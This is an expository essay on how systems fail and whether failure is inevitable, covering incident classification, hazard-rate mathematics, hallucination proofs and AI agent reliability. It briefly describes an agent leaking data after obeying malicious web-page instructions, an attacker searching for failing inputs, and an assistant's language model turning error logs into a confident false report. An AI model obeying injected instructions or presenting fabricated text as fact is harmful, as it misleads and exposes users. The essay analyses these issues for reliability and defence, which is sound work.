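"Human error" is an especially unreliable category. The National Research Council describes a US soldier in Afghanistan who entered the coordinates for an air strike into a satellite positioning device, saw a low-battery warning, changed the battery and pressed "Fire". The device was designed to reset the coordinates to its own position after a battery change, and the strike reportedly killed three soldiers. The designers could have foreseen that batteries would run down in the field, but an investigator could still call this an operator's mistake.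 The council blames a failure to consider the larger system in which the device worked. For similar reasons, the National Academies, the council's parent body, advise against assuming that a failure involving an operator is a usage error.

Sometimes several cause codes are equally defensible. In September 2004, controllers at a Los Angeles air traffic centre lost voice contact with aircraft because a software timer reached zero and shut the system down. The Federal Aviation Administration knew about the bug and was already distributing a patch. In the meantime, it had ordered staff to restart the system every 30 days, but they had not done so. An analyst could correctly record a design error, an operating error or a delay in maintenance.

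### AI systems

One early objection to the mismatch claim for AI was that many products had never worked. Deborah Raji and colleagues argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that companies and governments had deployed systems that could not do their stated task. For instance, a program meant to recognise criminals by their faces would not work in any setting, so its errors don't come from using it in the wrong one. The argument rests on examples and doesn't establish what share of AI failures are of this kind. The problem has probably become less common since 2022 because AI can now do many more tasks, though some, such as recognising criminals by their faces, remain impossible.

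A more recent study, *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), examines the failures of one AI agent, a personal assistant in daily use. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, uses language models from eight providers and sends its results over messaging apps. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the assistant was failing while all its automatic indicators showed it as healthy.

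| Class of silent failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody skipped an operational step, or a diagnostic tool did not work | 8 | 36% |
| Software swallowed an error or removed the information about its cause | 5 | 23% |
| Code relied on a false assumption about its surroundings or inputs | 4 | 18% |
| A language model turned an error into plausible but false text | 4 | 18% |
| The operating system or another platform behaved unexpectedly | 1 | 5% |

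Wu calls the third class "design-assumption mismatches", which sounds like what the mismatch argument predicts. In one of these incidents, a component looked in three places for a file that listed the available resources, but the installation process had put the file in a fourth. The component then switched to an unfiltered mode and stayed in it for five days. It logged the switch, but nobody noticed the entry. The tests had passed because their author had arranged the test files according to the same wrong assumption about the file's location.

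The assistant was doing its original job in a setting its designer had planned for, but its code didn't match the installation it was written for, so this was a design flaw in the sense used for Ariane 5. Another incident in the class was also a design flaw. A program relied on a language model to return its answer in a fixed number of lines, but the model occasionally left one out. Every later item then moved up a place, and users received messages with a separator where the title should have been. Language models often vary their output, and the designer could have allowed for it.

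Wu's other classes show that the cause an analyst assigns to an incident depends on which link in the chain of causes they record. In one incident, a malformed character made a request fail, and a logging function put the resulting error messages where the assistant expected research notes. A language model then looked for themes in the messages and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", an invented emergency at a company that hosts AI models. The assistant sent this analysis to the user as a routine digest. Wu separates the trigger of each incident (here the malformed character) from the amplifier that spread it (the logging function) and the concealer that hid it. Whether an analyst mostly blames outside events or the system's design depends on whether they classify incidents by trigger or by amplifier. Wu recommends repairing the amplifiers and concealers, because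 triggers such as malformed characters will keep occurring.

The study has serious limits as a guide to AI in general. Wu included only silent failures with a completed investigation, so the shares leave out obvious crashes and faults that nobody has found yet. Wu and Claude, an AI model that had helped to build the assistant, classified the incidents, and no independent coders checked their work. And because Wu designed, operated and owned the assistant, users had little opportunity to use it in ways its designer didn't expect. A product used by a million strangers might well have more mismatches.

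Investigators of such products may do better to look for several causes than for one. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose looking for several kinds of factors in every incident. System factors include the training data and the developer's standing instructions. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information the agent had on that occasion. Together these lead to what the researchers call cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. If an agent obeys malicious instructions on a web page and leaks private data, the investigator would record both the page and the developer's failure to filter what the agent reads.

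Contextual factors come closest to mismatch, but they also include conditions that a designer should expect. In one of the paper's examples, a customer service agent gives generic advice because a limit on requests sometimes keeps it from seeing a customer's order history. Ezell and colleagues accept that system and context can be hard to separate, and advise investigators to choose whichever category best helps them find a remedy. That makes sense for preventing the next incident, but it means that category totals would partly reflect which remedies the investigators had in mind.

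### Shares, rates and missing reports

A perfectly classified list of incidents would still not show how risky it is to use a system outside its operating envelope. Let u be the fraction of all use that falls outside the envelope, and let r₁ and r₂ be the failure rates inside and outside it. The share of failures that happen outside is then

u r₂ / (u r₂ + (1 − u) r₁).

Suppose a tenth of an assistant's tasks lie outside its envelope and it fails six times as often on those. They then account for 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9), or 40%, of its failures. Most failures happen inside the envelope, even though a task outside it is six times as likely to fail. An incident list is enough to calculate the 40%, but calculating the sixfold difference also requires knowing what share of all tasks lay outside the envelope. The studies of causes don't report that share. They can therefore count against the claim that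 mismatch causes *most* failures, but they don't show that using a system for the wrong job is safe.

A cause's share also depends on whether a study counts recalls or individual devices. Software accounted for 7.7% of the device recalls in the FDA's study. According to the National Research Council, software problems accounted for 41% of the individual pacemakers and implanted defibrillators recalled between 1990 and 2000. The two figures cover different products and years, but part of the gap may arise because a single software fault can affect every copy of a device.

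Many failures never appear in incident records. In a 1986 study of more than 1,000 medical device failures, GAO found that 9% had caused injury but only 1% were reported to the FDA. At least eight in nine of the failures that caused injury therefore went unreported.

Underreporting skews the share of failures attributed to each cause mainly when people report some kinds of failure less often than others. A nurse who has used a pump in a way the manual forbids has a reason to keep quiet that a nurse whose pump stopped during normal use doesn't have. Suppose design flaws and mismatches each cause 500 failures, and people report 10% of the failures from design flaws and 2% of those from mismatches. The list will contain 50 design failures and 10 mismatches, so design will seem to cause 83% of the failures when it causes half. A manufacturer that files its own reports may skew the figures the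 other way by blaming its customers.

People may not notice an AI agent's failures, and so may not report them. Wu estimates that a person reading the assistant's output caught about 70% of its silent failures, and the longest-lasting one went undiagnosed for 60 days. An owner who read the output less carefully would have recorded fewer failures, and the assistant would have looked more reliable.

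Public databases of AI incidents are also limited because companies contribute to them voluntarily and usually leave out sensitive details such as the agent's written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues want developers to log what an agent does, keep records of its design and tools, and give both to investigators on request. These records would make it easier to tell a design flaw from a mismatch. To calculate failure rates, developers would also have to count the tasks on which nothing went wrong.

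## What "inevitable" means as a probability

People use "inevitable" to mean different things, so even an accurate failure rate would not settle whether failure is inevitable. They may mean that a machine could fail, that it will fail if it runs forever, that it will probably fail before its owner retires it, or that at least one machine in a large fleet will fail.

Suppose a pump has a 1% chance of failing each year, whatever its age, and its owner plans to scrap it after ten years. In the table, R(t) is again the probability that the pump is still working at time t.

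| Claim | In terms of R(t) | Is it true of the pump? |
|---|---|---|
| Failure is possible | R(t) is below 1 for some t | Yes |
| Failure is certain given unlimited time | R(t) approaches 0 as t grows | Yes |
| Failure is likely within the service life L | R(L) is below one half | No, the chance over ten years is 9.6% |
| Failure is practically certain somewhere in a fleet of N | 1 − R(t)^N is close to 1 | Yes, for 1,000 independent pumps it is 99.996% in one year |

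The pump would be certain to fail if it ran forever, but about nine in ten owners will scrap theirs before it fails.

### Yampolskiy's argument

Yampolskiy's claim that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X goes back to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016). (The second author, listed at Microsoft, appears to be a joke about the company's spelling checker.) The argument runs roughly as follows:

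1. In thousands of years, people have not produced a single safety or security measure that did not eventually fail. Forgers have faked signatures, burglars have picked locks, and prisoners have escaped from the most secure prisons.
2. AI systems have failed too, from a 1959 program called the General Problem Solver, which could not solve real-world problems, to a chatbot that became abusive on Twitter in 2016.
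3. Every security system will therefore eventually fail, and so will every AI.
4. People can usually tolerate a failure of an ordinary system and learn from it. A single failure of a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, could be a catastrophe with no chance of recovery.
5. Such an AI is safe only if nothing ever gets past its safeguards, and no safeguard is that good.

Yampolskiy calls the rule about security systems the "Fundamental Theorem of Security" and advises anyone whose system has not failed to "just wait longer". *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (Yampolskiy, 2018) repeats that no system is completely secure.

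The rule is a generalisation from examples rather than a theorem. Burglars have picked locks, but plenty of locks are never picked. The history of locks is therefore good evidence that some lock in a large population will fail, but much weaker evidence that each one will. The list of AI failures has a similar limitation, because it records the first occurrence of each kind of failure and leaves out systems that worked until their owners switched them off. It also includes a Go program of world-champion standard that lost a game, which is a failure only if somebody required the program to win every time.

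The claim that a system will fail if we wait long enough is also hard to refute while the system is still running. But it is false for a system that is retired before it fails. For example, a safe that keeps burglars out until a scrapyard crushes it never failed as a safe.

At most, the argument shows that failure is certain given unlimited time. The conclusion about superintelligent AI requires more, because it depends on whether the AI fails while it is running, before people replace it or make it safer. But if one failure could kill everybody, even a 1% chance of it during the AI's service life would be a good reason for alarm. Yampolskiy's argument therefore depends much more on the size of the possible loss than on the claim that failure is inevitable.

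Yampolskiy and Spellchecker concede that engineers could, at best, build a "probabilistically safe system". They mean this as bad news, but every aircraft in service is also only probabilistically safe, so the probability of failure is what matters.

### When eventual failure is certain

A system is certain to fail eventually only if its cumulative hazard H(t), the running total of its hazard rate, grows without limit. The probability of surviving to time t is R(t) = exp(−H(t)), so if H(t) levels off at a finite value H∞, the system has a probability of exp(−H∞) of never failing.

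It is easier to see this with yearly figures. Let pₙ be the chance that a system fails in year n, given that it has survived until then. Its chance of surviving for ever is the product

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If every pₙ is below 1, this product is above zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite.

Suppose the chance of failure is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that. The yearly chances of failure add up to 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …, which is 2%. Multiplying the yearly chances of survival gives about 0.980, so the system has about a 98% chance of never failing, even though its risk is above zero in every year.

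People have made the same mistake about nuclear war. In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty", according to The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022). The article also describes a later version of the argument, in which a 1% chance of war in 40 years becomes 99% after 8,000 years. (At a constant rate it would be about 87%, and reaching 99% would take some 18,000 years.) Halving the risk every year would never bring any one year's risk to zero, as people who argue this way point out, but the total risk over all years would still be small.

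Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, calculated the risk for a slower decline. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% this year, and each year's chance is 80% of the previous year's, the total for all time is 0.01 / (1 − 0.8), or 5%.

The risk has to keep falling fast enough, however. *The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) showed that the eventual probability stays below 1 if the yearly risk falls by a constant percentage, but goes to 1 if that percentage itself shrinks at a constant rate. Suppose engineers cut a 1% yearly risk by a half, then by a quarter, then by an eighth, and so on. The risk never drops below about 0.29% a year, so the probability of an eventual failure still approaches 1 as the years add up.

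A yearly risk that falls towards zero can still make failure certain if it falls too slowly. If the chance of failure in year n is 1% divided by n, it is only one in 10,000 by the hundredth year. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the system is certain to fail eventually. The chance that it has failed would reach 50% after about 10³⁰ years, far longer than the age of the universe.

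The Strategist objects that arguments like Snow's treat each year as a separate coin flip, when one year's events can change the next year's odds. It argues that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it more likely in 1962. The product formula allows for this, since each pₙ is the chance of failure given survival so far, but the example undermines the assumption that this chance stays the same. Engineers who repair a fault after a near miss also lower the chance of failure in the following year.

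For a physical machine that runs for ever, the cumulative hazard almost certainly grows without limit. Parts wear out, and even if they did not, there would always be some risk of fire or earthquake. Even an average of one fatal earthquake every million years makes eventual failure certain. Yampolskiy's rule is therefore probably true of nearly every machine left running for ever, but for a reason that has little to do with AI and applies equally to other physical objects. How hazard rates change over the lives of real systems has to be measured.

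### Retirement and repair

Retirement stops the cumulative hazard from growing. If the cumulative hazard is 0.1 when the owner switches the system off, the system had about a 90% chance of finishing its service without a failure, regardless of how likely it would have been to fail if it had kept running.

But retirement helps less when another system takes over the same job. Suppose a hospital replaces its AI assistant every five years, and each assistant has a 1% chance per year of causing a serious error. Each assistant will probably be retired before it causes one, yet the hospital has a 63% chance of at least one serious error in a century. Which assistant caused the error makes no difference to patients. Anyone who calls failure inevitable therefore has to specify whether they mean that one system will fail or that the service will fail at some point as systems are replaced.

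Fast repair can make a failure unimportant without making it less likely. A server that fails once a year on average, and takes five minutes to restart, is almost certain to fail in any ten-year period. But it works 99.999% of the time, so its owner may find it acceptable.

Some repairs restore a system to its earlier state, and others remove the fault. Restarting the Patriot battery only reset its clock, whereas the new software corrected the arithmetic. If engineers only restore a system, failures continue at about the old rate. If they remove faults faster than they introduce new ones, the hazard rate falls, and the cumulative hazard may then stay finite. This is not guaranteed. In the medical device recalls, engineers had introduced most of the software defects during maintenance.

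Whether a system will eventually fail matters most when people intend to use it indefinitely and could not recover from a failure. The superintelligent AI that Yampolskiy describes may meet both conditions. Even then, reducing the risk every year would be worthwhile, because it could mean a 5% chance of catastrophe instead of certainty.

### Fleets and busy services

In a fleet of 1,000 units, each with a 1% chance of failing in a year, the expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.01, or ten. If the units fail independently, the chance that none of them fails is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. The manufacturer can be practically certain of at least one failure and should plan for about ten. The owner of any one unit still has a 99% chance of a year without a failure.

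The expected number of failures is ten whether or not they are independent, but the near certainty of at least one depends on independence. Suppose all the units run the same software, and a single event with a 1% chance of happening each year would make them all fail. On average, all thousand would fail in one year out of 100 and none in the other 99, which still averages ten failures a year. Copies of an AI model share their faults, so a fleet of them probably falls somewhere between failing independently and failing all at once. In Waymo's recall, for example, all the cars probably had the same defect, but only some met the conditions that triggered it.

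One AI service can have as much exposure as a whole fleet. If it handles ten million requests a day and fails on one in a million, it fails about ten times a day. A person who sends it 20 requests a day would wait 137 years, on average, for a failure. The company running the service and the person using it could therefore agree on the failure rate but disagree about whether failure is inevitable.

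### Proofs that language models must make errors

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems must make errors. Most of this work concerns hallucination, in which a language model produces a plausible but false statement.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gave an influential early proof. It treats a language model as a computable function, meaning a procedure a computer could carry out, that turns one string of text into another. A second function, f, gives the one correct answer to every input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its answer to at least one input differs from the answer f gives.

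The proof uses the diagonal argument, which the mathematician Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. We list a set of models at every stage of their training as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. We then choose a correct answer to s₀ that differs from h₀'s answer, a correct answer to s₁ that differs from h₁'s, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong.

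To produce infinitely many errors, we make the correct answer to each question sᵢ different from the answers given by models h₀ through hᵢ. Model h₅, for example, is then wrong about s₅ and every later question. The list can contain just one model, so for any computable model there is some f on which it errs infinitely often.

The proof is valid, but Xu and colleagues choose the correct answers specifically to contradict the models. Real facts, such as people's birthdays or the boiling point of water, aren't set that way. The proof shows that for every model there is a possible set of facts it would get wrong, but this doesn't mean the model gets the actual facts wrong. Xu and colleagues extend their conclusion to real models by arguing that the formal world is part of the real one, but that step needs more justification.

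The argument is stronger for specific tasks that need more computation than a model can do. One such task is listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ of these strings, so for n = 60 the list has more than a billion billion entries, and no existing model could finish it. This limit is real but predictable, and a sensible model would reply that the list is too long.

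Xu and colleagues also concede that their general theorem does not cover models that get information about the correct answers from a source outside their training examples, such as a database, and that a model that never answers does not hallucinate.

### How often the errors happen

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes from a similar proof that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", because each model fails on infinitely many inputs. This argument confuses the number of failing inputs with how often users run into them.

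Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) address this difference in their reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept the diagonal result and strengthen it by constructing a single set of acceptable answers for which every computable model errs on infinitely many inputs. But an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. For example, suppose a program receives the number 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. If it fails on every number above 20, it fails on infinitely many inputs, but receives one of them only about once in a million uses.

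Suzuki and colleagues then prove that a training procedure exists that can make the probability of hallucination as small as anyone likes. The procedure memorises its training examples and returns a blank for any other input. With enough examples, nearly every question users ask will already be in its memory.

The theorem assumes that the answers in the training data are all acceptable, that the training questions are independent samples from the same distribution as the users' questions, and that there are enough of them. The number required may be absurdly large, because it grows exponentially with the length of the input. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 206 trillion possible inputs of ten characters.

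Suzuki and colleagues want to use this model to show that the diagonal argument cannot explain the hallucinations people complain about, because the argument would apply equally to a model that almost never hallucinated. They do not recommend building such a model. They argue that if hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause must be the data or the algorithm. They also point out that information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending data, routinely neglects errors whose probability can be made arbitrarily small. Whether a user can neglect such errors depends on the harm they cause, which Suzuki and colleagues partly acknowledge by leaving each field to decide.

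*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) finds Xu and colleagues' definitions too restrictive to describe hallucination in practice. But it objects that the reply by Suzuki and colleagues works only in a closed environment, where users' questions match the training data. In an open world, people keep asking about things that the data did not cover. This applies the mismatch argument to training data, and it gives good reason to expect some errors but does not establish how often they occur.

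### Models that can decline to answer

Other researchers have proved results about how often models err. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, studied base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, in which they learn to imitate a large body of text. They compare writing true statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Let *err* be the share of a model's output that is wrong, and let *m* be its error rate when engineers use its probabilities to sort an equal mix of valid and invalid statements. Then

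err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which here means a mismatch between the probability that the model gives to a certain group of statements and how often they occur in the training text.

For example, if a person's birthday is missing from the training data, the model can't distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones better than chance, so m is about one half. The ratio |V|/|E| is tiny. If δ is small too, the bound is close to 100%, which means the model will nearly always be wrong when it produces a birthday for that person.

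Kalai and colleagues extend this to arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays, even if the data contain no errors. *Innovation* (2026) proves a related bound. Assuming that almost all statements missing from the data are false, the hallucination rate is proportional to how often a model goes beyond its data.

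These results are much more informative than the diagonal argument because they give a rate and identify the facts at risk. But Kalai and colleagues state that "hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". As a counterexample, they describe a system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It answers the questions it has stored, does well-formed sums, and otherwise replies "I don't know", so it never hallucinates. The bound does not rule this out because the system does not imitate the training text, which makes its δ large.

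Later training could teach a language model to abstain in the same way. Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucination partly on benchmarks that give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, a model that guesses a birthday has a one in 365 chance of a point, compared with no chance if it abstains. They propose telling the model in advance that wrong answers lose points. With a penalty of nine points, the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. If it is 80% sure, its expected score is 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1 for answering and zero for abstaining.

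Abstaining has a large effect on error rates. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary for general readers, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was wrong 75% of the time and abstained 1% of the time, while GPT-5-thinking-mini was wrong 26% of the time and abstained 52% of the time. The older model had slightly more correct answers, 24% against 22%, so it would rank higher on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers.

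*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in *Nature*, tested a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The published scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of the questions, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% and right answers from 71% to 61%. The hallucination rate therefore depended heavily on a design choice unrelated to any theorem. Without the remedy, however, all four models were badly overconfident. When the scoring deducted three or nine points for a wrong answer, each would have scored higher by never answering, even though the instructions stated the penalty.

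Whether abstaining counts as a failure depends on what the user needs. A doctor who needs a drug dose may prefer no answer to a wrong one, but a model that always abstains is useless. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) studies how many inputs a system can answer correctly without ever hallucinating. If the task is to answer every question, the database and calculator fail constantly, and Yampolskiy's rule is true of them.

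This ambiguity may explain why people took opposite messages from the same research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reported that language models will always hallucinate. OpenAI's summary lists the inevitability of hallucination as a misconception, because models can avoid false answers by abstaining. It also says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone can determine.

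### When somebody is looking for the failure

All these rates describe ordinary use. An attacker deliberately chooses requests to make the system fail, so a failure that is rare in ordinary use may be common under attack.

Suppose one ordinary request in ten million makes an AI system fail. A person who sends 1,000 requests has a 0.01% chance of seeing a failure. An attacker who sends ten million requests at random has a 63% chance of finding one, and an attacker who learns from the system's replies will probably need fewer. If the system responds consistently, the attacker can then repeat the request that worked and raise the failure rate from one in ten million to nearly 100%, without any change to the system.

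This seriously limits the reassurance that Suzuki and colleagues offer. Their small probability applies when users' questions follow the same distribution as the training data, but an attacker deliberately uses a different distribution. The existence of a failing input therefore matters more for security than for ordinary reliability.

Proving that a failing input exists does not show that an attack will succeed. The attacker still has to find the input, and the search may take more resources than the attack is worth. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), which concerns limits on controlling what language models output, makes this point about its own proof of infinitely many errors. The proof sets no minimum above zero for the average error rate and does not determine how likely a successful attack is or how many resources it would take, so developers have to measure these.

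The best defence of Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's rule is their description of AI safety as at least partly an adversarial field, like cryptography. Attackers keep trying and share what they learn, so there is less reason to expect the hazard rate to fall by itself. Many of the paper's historical examples are attacks, including picked locks and hacked computers. Its list of AI failures, however, deliberately leaves out hacking and other intentional causes, so its evidence about attacks comes mostly from other technologies.

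Defenders can also lower the odds of a successful attack by limiting how many requests one person may send and repairing weaknesses once they learn of them, and they can reduce the damage by restricting the system's permissions. If a limit of 1,000 requests holds, the random attacker in the example has the same 0.01% chance as the ordinary user. An attacker with many accounts could get around the limit, but would need more time and money. Safe makers have long rated safes in a similar way, by how long a skilled burglar with specified tools would need to open them. Buyers find the rating useful even though any safe can eventually be opened.

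## Whether failure becomes more or less likely as work goes on

A system may never fail if its hazard rate falls fast enough, so predicting failure depends partly on how that rate changes as the system works. An AI agent's hazard rate may change during a single task or over the months after deployment. It could rise on one of these time scales and fall on the other.

### The bathtub curve and the Weibull model

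Engineers often draw the hazard rate of a physical product as a "bathtub" curve, which falls at first, stays level, then rises. In a batch of new pumps, for example, a few have cracked seals and fail within weeks. The rest then fail at a low, steady rate from causes unrelated to age, such as power surges. After some years the bearings wear out and the rate climbs.

The right maintenance depends on the phase. While the failure rate is falling, the manufacturer can run every pump for a few weeks before selling it and scrap the ones that break. While the rate is level, replacing a working pump gains nothing, and the new one may have a cracked seal. Replacing working pumps makes sense only once the rate is rising.

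The Weibull model describes all three kinds of hazard rate with one formula. It gives the probability of surviving to time t, which earlier sections wrote as R(t), as

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k).

The number s sets the time scale. At t = s, about 37% of systems are still working, whatever the value of k. The number k determines how the hazard rate changes. The cumulative hazard is (t/s)^k, and the hazard rate is its slope:

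h(t) = (k/s)(t/s)^(k−1).

In a Weibull model with shape k and scale s, the hazard rate is constant at 1/s if k = 1, falls over time if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Doubling the time t multiplies the rate by 2^(k−1), which cuts it by about 24% if k = 0.6 and doubles it if k = 2. Engineers combine several Weibull curves to model a whole bathtub curve, because the hazard rate of a single Weibull curve never changes direction.

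### What takes the place of wear in software

A program doesn't wear out, but the things it depends on change. Pan and colleagues list several of these changes for AI systems. New users, sensors and policies alter the inputs, and the documents a system searches go out of date or get replaced. The makers of a software tool change its interface, so an agent's old commands stop working. An agent with a long-term memory may keep using facts that are no longer true.

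Suppose changes like these make another 0.1% of an assistant's tasks fail each month. If nobody repairs anything, 1.2% of its tasks fail after a year, and the hazard rate has risen steadily, as it might for a bearing that is wearing out. If engineers retest the assistant every three months and fix what they find, the share of tasks that fail never goes above 0.3%.

Real changes are often less gradual than this. A new version of a tool can suddenly break every task that uses it. Updates to the AI system can also add faults, as software updates did in most of the medical software recalls the FDA studied. Software therefore has no natural wear-out age, and its hazard rate depends heavily on how often people change it and its surroundings and how well they test those changes.

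### A half-life for AI agents

The main dispute about hazard rates in AI is over how they change during a single task. It began with data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR's tasks cover software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and it defines a task's length as the time a person needs to complete it. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

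In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, suggested that these data could be explained simply if an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, and its 50% horizon would be its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

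Under this model, an agent's 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times its 50% horizon. METR had estimated horizons of 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He thought long tasks might be chains of subtasks in which one failure ruins the whole task, and that agents might be bad at recovering from mistakes. But he compared the curves by eye and called for a formal test.

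People did not fit the model as well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would give them about a 0.4% chance on a 12-hour task, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord's paper gives the predicted chance as 6.25%, apparently because it halves the chance with each doubling of length instead of squaring it.)

Early in 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found k below 1 for every model. For the leading models k was about 0.6 to 0.9, and for the human testers it was about 0.37. Ord accepted the result in February in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. An extra parameter always makes a curve fit at least slightly better, but he was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. Newer models had longer horizons mainly because their hazard rate was lower throughout,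 while k had hardly changed.

The value of k matters most to someone who needs an agent to be very reliable. If T is the 50% horizon, a Weibull agent reaches a success rate of p on tasks of length

T × (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/k).

For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, this gives:

| | k = 1 | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 90% success | 9 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
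| Success rate on an eight-hour task | 0.4% | 9% |

A lower k makes the agent better at long tasks and worse at short ones, because more of its failures come early.

Ord concludes that these figures for high reliability are deeply uncertain, because they depend on which curve is fitted to the data. METR uses the log-logistic curve, which fits slightly better than the Weibull. The two nearly agree around 50% success, but Ord reports that the Weibull gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic does. The human value of k is another reason for caution. A person with a 50% horizon of one hour and a k of 0.37 would have a 99% horizon of 0.04 seconds, which is too short to do anything.

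### How a mix of tasks can hide a constant or rising rate

METR's curve compares an agent's success on short tasks with its success on other, longer tasks, instead of following the agent through a single task. The longer tasks may differ in difficulty as well as length. Ord warned in a footnote to the 2025 paper that this could make a constant hazard rate look like a falling one.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. Each hour, it fails on 10% of the easy tasks still under way and 50% of the hard ones.

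| Share failing in each hour | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Hard tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All tasks together | 30% | 24% | 19% |

Suppose an agent starts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. In the first hour it fails on 10 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, or 30% of the total. That leaves 90 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, so the overall failure rate is lower in the second hour. The rate keeps falling because the hard tasks drop out faster, even though the agent never gets more reliable at either kind.

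The overall failure rate can fall even while the rates on easy and hard tasks both rise. If the failure rates in three successive hours are 4%, 6% and 8% on the easy tasks and 60%, 70% and 80% on the hard ones, the overall rate falls from 32% to 25% to 16%.

Differences in task difficulty have also misled researchers studying real agents. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 coding agents on a benchmark of software repairs. Among agents attempting the same task, those that succeeded took more steps. Across all tasks, failed runs were longer than successful ones because harder tasks produce both longer runs and more failures. This can make long runs look like a bad sign when tasks of different difficulty are pooled.

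Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved how little METR's curve can reveal about the hazard rate within a task. METR's log-logistic curve has the form

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls with length. If β is 1 or less, a mix of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate can produce exactly this curve. The same is true of a Weibull curve with k of 1 or less.

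Zhao then considered a model in which every task has its own difficulty, Z, and a cumulative hazard of Z(t/s)^k. For a given k, some mix of difficulties can produce a log-logistic curve with steepness β if and only if k is at least β. Likewise, a Weibull curve fitted to all the tasks together gives only a minimum for the k within each task. Hamilton's value of 0.6 therefore means that k is at least 0.6, so the hazard rate within a task could be falling, constant or rising. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard rate, yet the fitted k was 0.53.

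This matters for deciding how to run an agent, but not for forecasting its success on a similar mix of tasks, because the overall curve already gives that forecast. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, and its owner can check the work after half an hour and hand it to a fresh copy. If the fresh copy starts with the hazard rate of a new run and the handover adds no risk of failure, the chance of success rises to 71% if k = 2, stays at 50% if k = 1, and drops to 40% if k = 0.6.

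### What repeated runs reveal

METR ran each agent on many of its tasks several times, and Zhao used the repeats to estimate k. In Zhao's model, a run of task length t succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k). Two independent runs of the same task both succeed with the square of that probability, exp(−2Z(t/s)^k), which is the same as the chance that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. This is true for every Z, so it is also true of the average over all tasks:

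P(both runs succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) t).

If k = 1, two runs both succeed on one-hour tasks as often as a single run succeeds on two-hour tasks. If k = 2, they both succeed as often as a single run does on tasks of only 1.4 hours. When this equivalent length is short, repeated runs mostly agree, so the tasks must differ a lot in difficulty. That variation would make the overall success rate fall gently as tasks get longer. If the real rate falls more steeply than that, the hazard rate within tasks must be rising.

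The method depends on several assumptions:

1. Runs of the same task are independent and have the same chance of success.
2. The spread of difficulties, Z, is the same for short tasks as for long ones.
3. The timing of runs, the choice of which to repeat and the exclusion of runs with fatal errors carry no information about the results.
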